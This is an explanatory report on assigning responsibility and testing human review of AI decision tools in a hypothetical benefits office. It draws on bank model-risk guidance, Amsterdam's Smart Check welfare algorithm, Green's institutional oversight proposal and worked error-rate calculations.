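The *provider's contact* is a named person at the software company who tells the office about known faults and planned updates. This person makes no decisions inside the office and answers to it only through the contract, so the office has to negotiate what it needs before signing. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends contract terms on monitoring, access, audit, information, continuity and termination. If the provider won't disclose enough, the draft's second-best options include extra testing, limiting the tool to low-risk uses at first, and closer human oversight. Negotiations can be slow. The Bank of England's *Summary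 of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that banks and insurers at the Bank's meetings in late 2025 complained that AI providers were often unfamiliar with the requirements regulated firms must meet.

### Who does what at each stage

A responsibility matrix records how these people share the work. In the usual version, the *responsible* person does the task and the *accountable* person answers for the result. People who are *consulted* give their view before the decision, and people who are *informed* hear about it afterwards. The table shows the matrix for the benefits office.

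| Stage | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | System owner | Executive | Board, data protection officer, caseworkers | Auditor |
| Design or purchase | System owner, with the office's buyers | Executive | Validator, data protection officer, caseworkers, provider's contact | Auditor |
| Testing | Validator | Validator | System owner, caseworkers, provider's contact | Executive, board, auditor |
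| Deployment | System owner | Executive | Validator, data protection officer | Board, caseworkers, provider's contact, auditor |
| Operation: each claim | Caseworker | System owner | Claimant, where facts are missing | Claimant |
| Operation: the tool as a whole | System owner | Executive | Caseworkers, validator, provider's contact | Board, data protection officer, auditor |
| Change | System owner | Executive | Validator, data protection officer, caseworkers, provider's contact | Board, auditor |
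| Retirement | System owner | Executive | Data protection officer, caseworkers, provider's contact | Board, auditor, claimants with open claims |

Each row has only one accountable person, because two people who share a duty can each assume that the other is handling it. The validator is accountable only for testing. If the system owner were accountable for that stage, he would be in charge of the person who has to tell him if the tool doesn't work. The auditor is listed as "informed" in every row except the one for individual claims, but never as "consulted", because an auditor who helped design the process would have trouble criticising it later.

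The fifth row will be the most controversial. It makes the system owner accountable for decisions on individual claims, even though a caseworker makes them. The caseworker still has to explain her reasoning to the owner, and to a tribunal if it asks. But the owner sets her caseload and decides what she sees on her screen, so when many of her decisions are wrong, the causes are mostly things that he can change and she can't.

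Caseworkers appear in the "consulted" column at nearly every other stage because they know things about the work that manuals leave out. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) uses the diaries of two engineers at a software company to study how the company built a customer-support chatbot. The first prototype relied on the company's manuals, and its answers often differed from how support staff solved problems. The team rebuilt it around human-written procedures and gave support staff a tool to update topics and record questions the chatbot couldn't resolve.

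The same study gives a reason not to trust a matrix too much. Suksakul and colleagues concluded from the diaries and interviews with eight AI experts that people negotiated authority as they worked, often beyond their formal roles, depending on who had the expertise and how confident they were in the output. The sample is small, but most people who have worked in an office will recognise the pattern. After its first serious mistake, the benefits office could list who actually made each decision that led to it and compare the names with the matrix. If an engineer at the provider has in practice been deciding which claims count as suspicious, the office should either take that decision back or admit that it has given it away.

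### The three lines model

Banks and many other large organisations sort these roles into three groups, called the *three lines* or *three lines of defence*. The first line runs the business and owns its risks. In the benefits office, it includes the caseworkers, the system owner and the executive. The validator and the compliance or data protection officer form the second line, which sets standards and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line and checks whether the other two work.

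The Financial Stability Board's draft applies the three lines to AI. The first line assesses what a system is for, how much it matters and what could go wrong. The second line tracks AI risks across the institution and makes its own assessment of matters such as data quality and performance. The third gives independent assurance, with more effort where the stakes are higher. Everyone who tests, evaluates or audits a system must be separate from its developers and have enough skill and authority to challenge them.

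Suppose the provider offers an update that makes the benefits tool faster. The system owner wants it because claims are piling up. The validator runs it on last year's claims and objects because it refuses more people with irregular incomes. A year later the auditor checks whether anyone acted on the objection. The office would learn about the problem from appeals if it had no second line. Without the third, the system owner could overrule the validator, and the owner's superiors might never hear of it.

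The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated the failures of British banks after the 2008 crisis, wrote in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that the three lines model had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that banks had blurred responsibilities, and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. The banks had all three lines on their organisation charts, so an institution that adopts the model without giving the second line any power to stop the first line's work should expect the same result.

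A second line with power can also delay AI projects. Firms at the Bank of England's meetings said this could happen when risk staff were cautious, partly because few of those staff had the necessary AI skills and partly because they wanted to be able to prove compliance. Participants disagreed about whether this much caution was good. In a benefits office, a six-month delay to a tool that would pay people faster also harms claimants, but that harm won't show up in appeals.

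### What banks do with their models

Banks have worked longer than most institutions on controlling software that makes predictions, such as how likely a borrower is to repay. They call this *model risk management*. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026, Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture said its lessons also apply to his firm's work with media, retail and telecommunications companies.

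From 2011, the main guidance for US banks was a letter known as SR 11-7. Three banking regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), so policies that still rely on SR 11-7 are out of date. Under the new guidance, a bank building a model to score loan applicants would start with a clear statement of purpose. The developers test the model with help from the people who will use it. Validation normally comes before first use and has two main parts. One checks whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense, and the other, *outcomes analysis*, compares the model's predictions with what happened. After launch the bank keeps monitoring the model, because a model that predicted defaults well in a boom may do badly in a recession. If the bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can limit the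 model's use or monitor it more closely in the meantime.

The most useful idea for other institutions is *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by objective, independent experts with enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. Institutions most easily neglect standing. An analyst in the benefits office might have a doctorate and no connection to the project, but if she can only write a memo that the system owner is free to ignore, she isn't providing effective challenge. The Federal Reserve also says that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on the organisation chart. A small office could therefore borrow a statistician from another agency instead of setting up a department.

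Regulators expect the current guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents, because regulators consider both new and quickly changing. It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that explains the score to a rejected borrower. The bank must use its general risk practices to work out suitable controls for the chatbot. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

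Even where the guidance applies, its methods may not suit newer systems. Several firms told the Bank of England that validation has traditionally focused on how a model turns inputs into outputs, and that this approach must change as generative AI and agents spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

A benefits office that adopts banks' model risk practices should also change the definition of the risk. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank loses money when it wrongly lends to someone, so it has a reason to look for the error, but a benefits office saves money when it wrongly refuses someone. Outcomes analysis can also miss wrongful refusals. A lender finds out which borrowers default but never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and the office learns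 which refusals were wrong only if claimants appeal or someone re-examines the files. An office that copied bank practice exactly could therefore have excellent controls against overpayment but still miss wrongful refusals.

### A central committee or the business units

Large institutions also have to decide whether to centralise these decisions. A hospital group might send every AI proposal to one committee, or let radiology and billing each oversee their own tools. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board favours neither approach. It says centralised models offer consistent oversight and standards, while decentralised ones give units flexibility and use their specialist knowledge.

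The case for a committee is strongest where expertise is scarce. A hospital may have two people who can read a validation report properly, so it makes sense for them to read every report. A committee can also refuse a department head who has already promised the savings to the finance director. It can see connections that a single department would miss, such as five departments depending on the same provider. To help with this, some large banks keep a central inventory that records each AI system's purpose, risk rating, dependencies, approvals and responsible staff. The draft mentions other banks with less AI that use spreadsheets, which would be enough for an office with one tool.

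The argument for making business units responsible is that they know the work and live with the consequences. The head of claims will notice within days that caseworkers have stopped reading the tool's explanations, while a committee that meets once a month may not hear about it for months. Committees also make it harder to say who is accountable. If twelve people approved the benefits tool, each can say that they relied on the others, which recreates the problem of many hands within the committee. Worse, the head of claims can avoid responsibility by saying that the committee approved the tool.

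On balance, the unit should own each tool and make one manager answerable for it. The committee should set minimum standards, keep the inventory and have the power to block risky uses. This is a version of the hybrid model that the draft also describes, and it avoids making a committee accountable for tools that none of its members runs. It works less well when a unit is too small or too weak to manage its provider. A rural clinic with one administrator, for example, probably needs the centre to own the tool outright.

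### Accountability at the top, and distrust of overseers

Some financial regulators now doubt that a human in the loop should be central to these arrangements. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability.

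A good argument for this view is that the caseworker sees only one claim at a time. She can't see that refusals of self-employed people have doubled since the last update, and even if she suspected it, she couldn't renegotiate the contract or take the tool out of use. The executive can do both. An institution that treats the caseworker as its main protection may leave nobody looking at the whole process. Volume makes the problem worse. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed the speed of AI progress in *Agents of change* (2026), a June speech to central bankers. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her as saying that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated accountability frameworks may be necessary.

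But accountability at the top works slowly. If a bank's trading software loses money, the regulator can hold an executive to account afterwards, and that prospect may make her more careful beforehand. A family whose benefits are wrongly stopped in November needs someone to correct the decision that month. The regulators' argument therefore seems stronger for losses that an institution can absorb and compensate for later than for individual decisions that do immediate harm.

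In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute argues that human overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and that institutions should plan for this. He takes the idea from democratic theory. Voters may like a president, but the constitution still provides for elections and courts in case their judgment turns out to be wrong. In the same way, the benefits office can respect its caseworkers and still have someone review the quality of their oversight.

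Laux gave a practical example on the institute's podcast. A company appoints someone to oversee an AI system, hands her two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, and ticks the box for "instructed". The company would have to test her afterwards to know whether the instructions worked. He accepted that testing is slow and expensive, and that checklists are easier to scale. He also mentioned research in which people trusted an AI system more when they heard it had a human in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. This should worry executives in particular, because boards tend to stop discussing the risks once they are told that a human reviews the system.

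The officials want someone senior to answer for the whole process, and Laux wants evidence that each part of it works, including the people. These aims support each other, because an executive who has to answer for wrong refusals has a reason to pay for Laux's tests, and without them she knows little about the process she is answering for. In its own draft, the Financial Stability Board asks institutions to assess whether human overseers are effective, and to investigate when they approve all of an AI agent's recommendations without changes. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version, published on 15 October, kept both accountability and human oversight among its 12 practices, all of which are voluntary.

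### Why blame and control come apart

Badly assigned responsibility tends to fall on the person closest to the error. M.C. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed whether the system had sent a valve the signal to close, not whether the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and the operators who relied on the light took much of the blame. Laux gives the more recent example of two crashes of Boeing aircraft. People first blamed the pilots, until it emerged that an automated system had kept pushing the nose down.

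This could easily happen in the benefits office. Suppose the tool wrongly refuses a freelance musician because it treats one good month as her regular income. The caseworker approves the refusal, and her name is on the letter. Investigators who ask only who signed will stop at the caseworker and miss others who had more control over the outcome and could have prevented the mistake. The provider's contact knew that the tool handled irregular income badly but put the warning on page 60 of the manual. The system owner set a target that left two minutes per claim and allowed the bank statements to be hidden on the screen. The executive approved the launch although the validator had tested the tool on hardly any self-employed claimants.

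The remedy is to allocate authority and responsibility together. For every result that someone must answer for, the office should be able to name the decision that would have changed it, and the same person should make that decision. If the caseworker is to answer for refusals of freelancers' claims, she needs the bank statements, the time to read them, and the power to send all freelancers' claims to manual processing until the system owner has looked at the problem. If the office doesn't want to give her these, the system owner has to answer for the refusals instead.

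The rule still holds careless staff responsible, though managers may object that anyone can claim to have lacked control. A caseworker who had the statements open and plenty of time, but approved the refusal without looking, had control and should answer for it. A more serious difficulty is that formal authority can be worthless in practice. A caseworker may be allowed to override the tool but have to write a page of justification each time, while agreeing takes one click. If she never overrides it, an investigator will find that she had full authority and didn't use it, which will make her look guiltier than someone who had none.

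### Outside evaluators at AI laboratories

Apart from the provider's contact and the claimant, everyone in the responsibility table works for the benefits office, including the auditor, whose salary it pays. But a public agency is also checked by tribunals and state auditors, which it doesn't choose and can't dismiss. Companies that build advanced AI systems also let outsiders check their work, often by voluntary agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examine some of their models before release.

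This is a much weaker check than a bank faces from its regulator. A bank doesn't choose its examiners or negotiate their access, and the examiners can use the regulator's legal powers. METR can publish criticism, which gives the companies a reason to behave well, but it can't fine them or order them to stop anything. In Bovens's terms, METR is a forum that can question and judge the companies, but any consequences have to come from customers, governments or the companies' own boards.

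Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. An institution that invites evaluators in should write down beforehand what staff may tell them and who decides when staff and management disagree about what can be shared.

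## Deciding before deployment whether human review can work

A caseworker can have the right role, training and authority and still miss most of the tool's mistakes. The benefits office should find out whether this will happen before the tool goes live, when it is easiest to stop. A year later, managers may have cut caseworkers' posts to pay for the tool, and switching it off could leave thousands of households waiting for money.

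### Green's case against assuming that review works

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on how people should oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice. The other seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely, but they suggested that a reviewer must be able to reject the advice, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh all the relevant information.

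Green first objects that these policies assume abilities that people mostly lack. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Discretion helps only if officials use it well, and he cites research in which people often rejected good advice and accepted bad advice. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and automation bias persists even after training. He also argues that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then give the same staff the harder job of judging its predictions.

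Green's second objection is that oversight makes bad systems easier to adopt, because it looks like a safeguard. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court had doubts about the software's accuracy and fairness, so it relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it isn't allowed to change any. He thinks the court should have asked whether the software was good enough to influence a sentence.

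Oversight also gives leaders someone to blame, as Elish warned in her work on moral crumple zones. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers who used it, and so did the police chief, who had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The evidence for the first objection is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He mentions a child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The research shows that nobody should assume human review will work, but it doesn't show that review will fail in any particular office. That weaker claim is enough to support his proposal.

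He calls the proposal *institutional oversight*. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and give evidence that its staff can carry out the oversight it plans. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. Until the agency produces that evidence, everyone should presume that the oversight doesn't work. None of the policies he reviewed required such a test before launch. The AI Act's fundamental rights assessment only partly fills the gap, since deployers have to describe their oversight but not prove that it works.

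### Whether to automate, and what the tool may decide

Green would first rule out uses he considers unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is, including facial recognition by the police. For other uses, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes.

In the benefits office, checking whether someone's income is under the limit needs little discretion. If a tool has passed rigorous tests on that question, it could do most of the checking, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. Deciding whether someone had a good reason to quit a job needs more discretion, because the rule can't list every good reason in advance. If the tool is also unreliable, staff should make that decision alone. In mixed cases, such as a reliable tool and a decision that needs discretion, Green would have people decide by default, with the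 algorithm involved only as far as research shows that it helps them.

The first document is therefore a short justification in which the accountable executive describes the problem, the alternatives and the reason for choosing AI. The alternatives matter because, as Green notes, an institution that rejects an algorithm can still make other changes. If claims are late because people forget to attach payslips, a better form might reduce delays more than any AI tool. The executive can refuse the proposal at this stage if the use is unacceptable in principle or if something simpler would work.

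The second document is a statement of scope. It might let the tool recommend payment or refusal based on income, but not based on whether someone had a good reason to quit. The office should exclude any type of decision that depends on open-ended judgement or that nobody has tested the tool on.

According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, an advisory group that included people on benefits, about Smart Check, an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. In March 2022 the group told the city to stop, arguing that screening everyone by algorithm was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped some variables, including age, but continued the project. Better test results could not have answered the group's objection that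 fraud was too rare to justify the method.

### Writing down how the oversight will work

Once the office knows what the tool may decide, it has to plan how people will handle the tool's mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Susanne Gaube, Markus Langer, Tim Miller and colleagues, offers a framework that defines human oversight as deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law require it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a signature that never changes an outcome would not qualify.

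Human oversight can work in three increasingly demanding ways. People can take over when the system fails, catch its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. An office should decide which of these it is claiming. Caseworkers who remember how to process a claim by hand can take over during a breakdown, but they may not notice a wrong recommendation on an ordinary day.

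The framework separates the work itself from the oversight of it, and divides the oversight into layers.

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs. A caseworker sees that the tool has misread a payslip and pays the claim.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns and changes the system. The system owner notices that refusals of self-employed people are rising and has the provider retrain the tool.
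- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer reads the complaints and can demand changes.

People in every layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then monitor again to see what the intervention did. Someone who can't fix a problem passes it to another layer.

Gaube and colleagues also list what the cycle needs to work. The overseer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. She must then be able to act, and the action must be feasible at the time. In the freelance musician's case, a caseworker could have the bank statements, the time and the authority to pay, and still fail to realise that one good month was unusual.

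The framework comes with a template, which would be the office's third document. The first part describes the task, the AI system and its known weaknesses, the people who use it, and the organisation around them. For each layer of oversight, the office then fills in the purpose, technology, staff and organisation, followed by the four steps of the cycle.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, software transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors that can lower scores, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician watches the overall figures, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair.

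Writing down who would do what, and when, exposed a risk that responsibility would be diffused across two designated overseers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* doesn't identify the two, but the completed template suggests how this could happen. The technician and the compliance officers can both stop the scoring and are supposed to warn each other, but when to do either is left to their discretion. If scores for non-native speakers start to fall, the technician could send a warning and wait for compliance to act, while compliance assumes the technician is fixing the problem. The employer could solve this by naming one person who must suspend the scoring when the gap reaches a set size.

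The same template lists a more serious risk, that reviewers may miss bad scores because there are many applicants and little time to check each score. An employer that writes this about its own reviewers has a reason not to proceed until it changes the workload.

The template can't show whether the planned oversight will work. The paper's co-authors filled in all four examples, and a careful author could fill in the template convincingly for an arrangement that can't work. The template is most useful for finding gaps on paper before the office spends money on a test.

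### What the purchase contract must secure

The office can use the template to work out what to ask for in the contract, which needs at least four things.

For every claim, the office needs to log the tool's version, the data it used, its recommendation, what the caseworker saw, what she decided and how long she had the file open. Otherwise it won't be able to tell whether she reviewed the claim carefully or just clicked through.

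Before purchase and after every change, the validator must be able to test the tool on the office's own past claims, not just on examples the provider chose. The validator must also be able to show the results to auditors and tribunals.

An update can leave the office using a version of the tool that it hasn't tested. The contract should require advance notice of what will change and let the office keep the old version until the validator has repeated the tests on the new one.

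The office should be able to switch the tool off for all claims, or just for freelancers, without the provider's help. It should also check whether the pricing includes a minimum fee, because the system owner will hesitate to pause a tool that the office has to pay for anyway.

This step should produce a signed contract, ideally with a schedule that links each term to a duty in the template. If the provider refuses to give logs or test access, the office should reject the provider, because it could never gather the evidence that its reviewers catch errors. A small office may have few providers to choose from and little bargaining power. It could buy jointly with other offices, but it shouldn't accept a promise of extra human review in place of the logs, because it couldn't check that review either.

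### Checking the data and the labels

An AI tool learns from past cases, each with a *label* that records the supposedly correct answer. In the benefits office, the labels are old decisions to pay or refuse. If caseworkers used to refuse freelancers wrongly, the tool will learn to do the same. It will still score well when tested against those labels, because the test measures agreement with the old caseworkers rather than with the law.

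Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of the beneficiary population. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective interpretation.

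Before using the model on live applications, the city ran it on recent ones and had experts re-investigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city reduced the gap by giving some training cases more weight than others. In the 2023 live pilot, however, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. A good result on past applications is therefore a reason to run a pilot before full deployment.

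The office must also choose its measure of fairness before it sees the results, because someone who picks the measure afterwards can usually find one that makes the tool look fair. Amsterdam's original model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones, so by that measure it was unfair to non-Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch had done nothing wrong, which makes it look harsher on Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports explains that when the true rates differ between groups, improving one measure makes another worse.

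The validator should record all this in a data report, along with the results of a blind re-check of some labels. If two experienced caseworkers, working separately, disagree on one in five past refusals, the office has no reliable answers to train or test a tool on, and the validator should advise against continuing.

### A pilot that could stop the project

Sources disagree about the results of Amsterdam's pilot. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance of finding a problem hardly changed. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms. The sources also disagree about whether the pilot compared the two methods. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse found that the model fully replaced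 the old process, so the city could no longer compare them. The benefits office can avoid this confusion by comparing staff alone, the tool alone, and staff using the tool.

This stage uses 2,000 recent claims, drawn at random, with the original decisions hidden, and it doesn't affect any claimant. Two caseworkers, chosen at random, decide each claim separately, and only one of them sees the tool's recommendation. Both get the full file and the time they would normally have, because reviewers who do well with twenty minutes per claim may do badly with two. The tool's recommendation is the third result. A panel of experienced staff then determines the right answer without knowing where each result came from.

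Suppose the results are as follows (the figures are invented).

| Who decides | Eligible people refused | Ineligible people paid | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 80 | 130 | 210 |
| Tool alone | 118 | 60 | 178 |
| Staff using the tool | 104 | 72 | 176 |

Staff using the tool refuse 104 eligible people, whereas the same staff would have refused 80 without it. At 10,000 claims a month, the extra 24 refusals become about 120 a month. The project team could still present the human review as a success, because staff using the tool make the fewest errors overall and reduce the tool's wrong refusals from 118 to 104.

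The office should write its stopping rule before the pilot begins. The project stops if staff using the tool wrongly refuse more eligible people than staff working alone, either overall or in a group the office has named in advance, such as the self-employed. The validator should check whether the difference could be luck by looking at claims where a caseworker with the tool and one without it disagreed. If those with the tool wrongly refused 37 people whom their colleagues paid, and the reverse happened only 13 times, luck is an unlikely explanation.

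If staff using the tool make as many errors as the tool does alone, their review isn't improving accuracy, and the office can't count it as a safeguard. The office would then have to redesign the review or justify using the tool without it.

If the tool passes, the next step is a limited live trial, because people may be more careful when they know they are in a test. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to run one even where a human must make every final decision. For each new claim, a computer randomly determines whether the caseworker sees the recommendation. Claimants can be told about the trial but not which group they are in, so that the recommendation affects them only through the caseworker's decision.

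Their method also gets round the *selective labels problem*, the difficulty that the office can check the people it paid but may never hear again from those it refused. In each group, the number of eligible people wrongly refused equals all the eligible people minus those who were paid. The office doesn't know how many eligible people there are, but random assignment makes the number about the same in two groups of equal size, so it cancels out when the office compares them:

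*extra wrong refusals with the tool = eligible people paid without the tool − eligible people paid with it*

If later checks find 3,900 eligible people among those paid in the group without the tool, and 3,780 in an equally large group with it, the tool led to about 120 extra wrong refusals. The office can estimate this without reopening any refused claims. But caseworkers may learn habits from the tool and apply them to claims where they can't see it, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.

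Ben-Michael and colleagues used the method on bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where risk scores did not make a judge's decisions significantly more accurate. An institution may find the same about its own tool and should plan for that result. The pilot produces a dated protocol that includes the stopping rule, and a report of the results.

### Who signs the release

The accountable executive signs the release, but only after the validator has given a written opinion on the evidence. The release record should state what the tool may decide, how it performed, what remains uncertain and under what conditions it may run. One condition might be that caseworkers keep handling freelancers' claims until there is better evidence. If the executive launches against the validator's advice, she should give her reasons in the record and send the record to the board. She can refuse to release the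 tool if the pilot met the stopping rule, or if even one of the earlier documents is missing.

The record should also separate what the office has measured from what it hopes is true. During Amsterdam's pilot, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, already listed as an advantage that the model could select applications for investigation better than a staff member could. Internal tests had suggested this, but the pilot was meant to test whether it held for live applications.

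Green also wants public agencies to get outside approval. His model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires a city department to publish a report on a surveillance technology's uses and impacts, discuss it at a public meeting and get the City Council's approval before using the technology. By contrast, Amsterdam's council members first heard about the Smart Check pilot in the month it was due to start, and nobody asked them to vote on it. The city official in charge of social affairs stopped the project that November. Elected bodies can misjudge evidence, and a vote doesn't improve a weak pilot. But requiring a vote forces leaders to defend the tool in public before it harms anyone, which makes it harder to blame a caseworker later.

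### The cost of testing and the flaws of unaided decisions

One objection to Green's proposal is that it is expensive. Amsterdam estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, and it ended up without a tool. But the city had projected savings of €2.4 million a year, so finding out that the tool wasn't ready cost less than three months of those savings.

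The benefits office's first test would take much less work than that. The panel doesn't have to decide all 2,000 claims. When the tool and both caseworkers agree, they are all right or all wrong, so the claim can't affect the comparison. The panel could examine 300 disputed claims and a sample of 200 others to look for shared mistakes. With two people each spending twenty minutes on every claim, that would take about 330 hours. The caseworkers' 4,000 decisions, at ten minutes each, would take about 670 more. The total is roughly seven months' work for one person, for a tool that would affect 120,000 claims a year. That would be too much for software that sorts the post, and Green reserves his process for high-stakes uses. Delay also harms claimants if the tool would have paid them faster. These are reasons to scale the test to the stakes, but they don't justify launching a refusal tool untested.

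The other objection is that unaided people also make bad decisions. When Amsterdam tested its own caseworkers, it found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Stopping Smart Check meant going back to that process, which Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than people.

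This is a good argument against demanding perfection. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city stopped the project because it couldn't rule out unintended discrimination, a standard its caseworkers could not have met either. The argument is weaker against Green, who asks whether the algorithm improves on what people do without it. There is also some reason to be stricter with the tool, since one fault in it can affect all 10,000 claims in a month, while a careless caseworker affects only her own.

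The objection does show that stopping the project isn't enough. In the invented results, staff working alone still wrongly refused 80 people out of 2,000, or about 400 a month, and the office now knows this. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

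## Choosing which decisions people review

After a tool passes its pilot, the benefits office has to decide which recommendations a caseworker should check before they take effect. Checking all of them can introduce errors, because caseworkers sometimes change a correct recommendation into a wrong one. When the tool is usually right, they have far more chances to do that than to fix a mistake. They also have limited time.

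### Stakes, reversibility, speed and detectability

Regulators often start by considering the potential harm. *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a guide from Singapore's data protection regulator (PDPC), bases the level of human involvement on how severe and probable the harm is. An online shop can recommend products with no human involvement, because a customer can ignore a bad recommendation.

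It also matters whether anyone can undo the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the four impact levels in Canada's directive, which run from reversible and brief effects to irreversible and perpetual ones. If the office wrongly pays a claim, it can ask for the money back, though a poor household may struggle to repay it. But a family whose claim is wrongly refused may lose its home, and winning an appeal won't bring the home back. People should therefore review a decision before the step that nobody can undo. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends the same rule for AI that writes software.

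Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to review them first. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), case-by-case review makes sense only if the time available is longer than a competent reviewer needs. A bank has about a second to approve a card payment, so its software has to act within limits that people set in advance. The bank might let the software block a payment but not close an account.

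Reviewers can correct only the errors they can see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists detectability among the conditions for catching errors, along with the overseer's ability and the available interventions. A caseworker reviewing one claimant's file can spot a misread payslip, but not a pattern across thousands of files.

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Can someone undo it? | Time available | Where errors show up | Suitable arrangement |
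|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a benefit claim | Severe | Not always | Days | Mostly in the claimant's file | In the loop |
| Block a suspicious card payment | Usually small | Yes, when the customer calls | About a second | In customers' complaints | On the loop |
| Choose which claims staff open first | Small for each claim | Yes | Hours | In waiting times for different groups | Over the loop |

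An institution can combine these arrangements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) suggests that people monitor the system in general and approve individual decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. But no arrangement suits a decision that is irreversible, is made too fast to review and could be wrong in ways nobody can see, so the institution shouldn't automate it.

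### When review removes more errors than it adds

Putting a caseworker in the loop for refusals helps only if she makes them more accurate overall. Let *e* be the tool's error rate. The *catch rate*, *h*, is the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers correct. The *false override rate*, *f*, is the share of correct recommendations that they change into wrong ones. For each claim, review removes *e·h* errors on average and adds *(1 − e)·f*. It reduces the total only if

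*e·h > (1 − e)·f*

Suppose the tool gets 500 of the month's 10,000 claims wrong, so *e* is 5%. (These figures are invented and separate from the pilot's.) Caseworkers review every claim, with a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 4%. They correct 300 errors, which leaves 200. But they also turn 380 of the 9,500 correct recommendations into wrong decisions, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 500 to 580.

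There are 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so even a small false override rate adds many errors. A supervisor who saw only the 300 corrections would miss these errors and think the review was going very well. Rearranging the condition shows that review adds as many errors as it removes when the tool's error rate is *f/(f + h)*, or 6.25% for these caseworkers. If the tool got 10% of claims wrong, the same people would cut the errors from 1,000 to 760. When the provider improves the tool, review that once helped can therefore become harmful, even though the caseworkers are as good as before.

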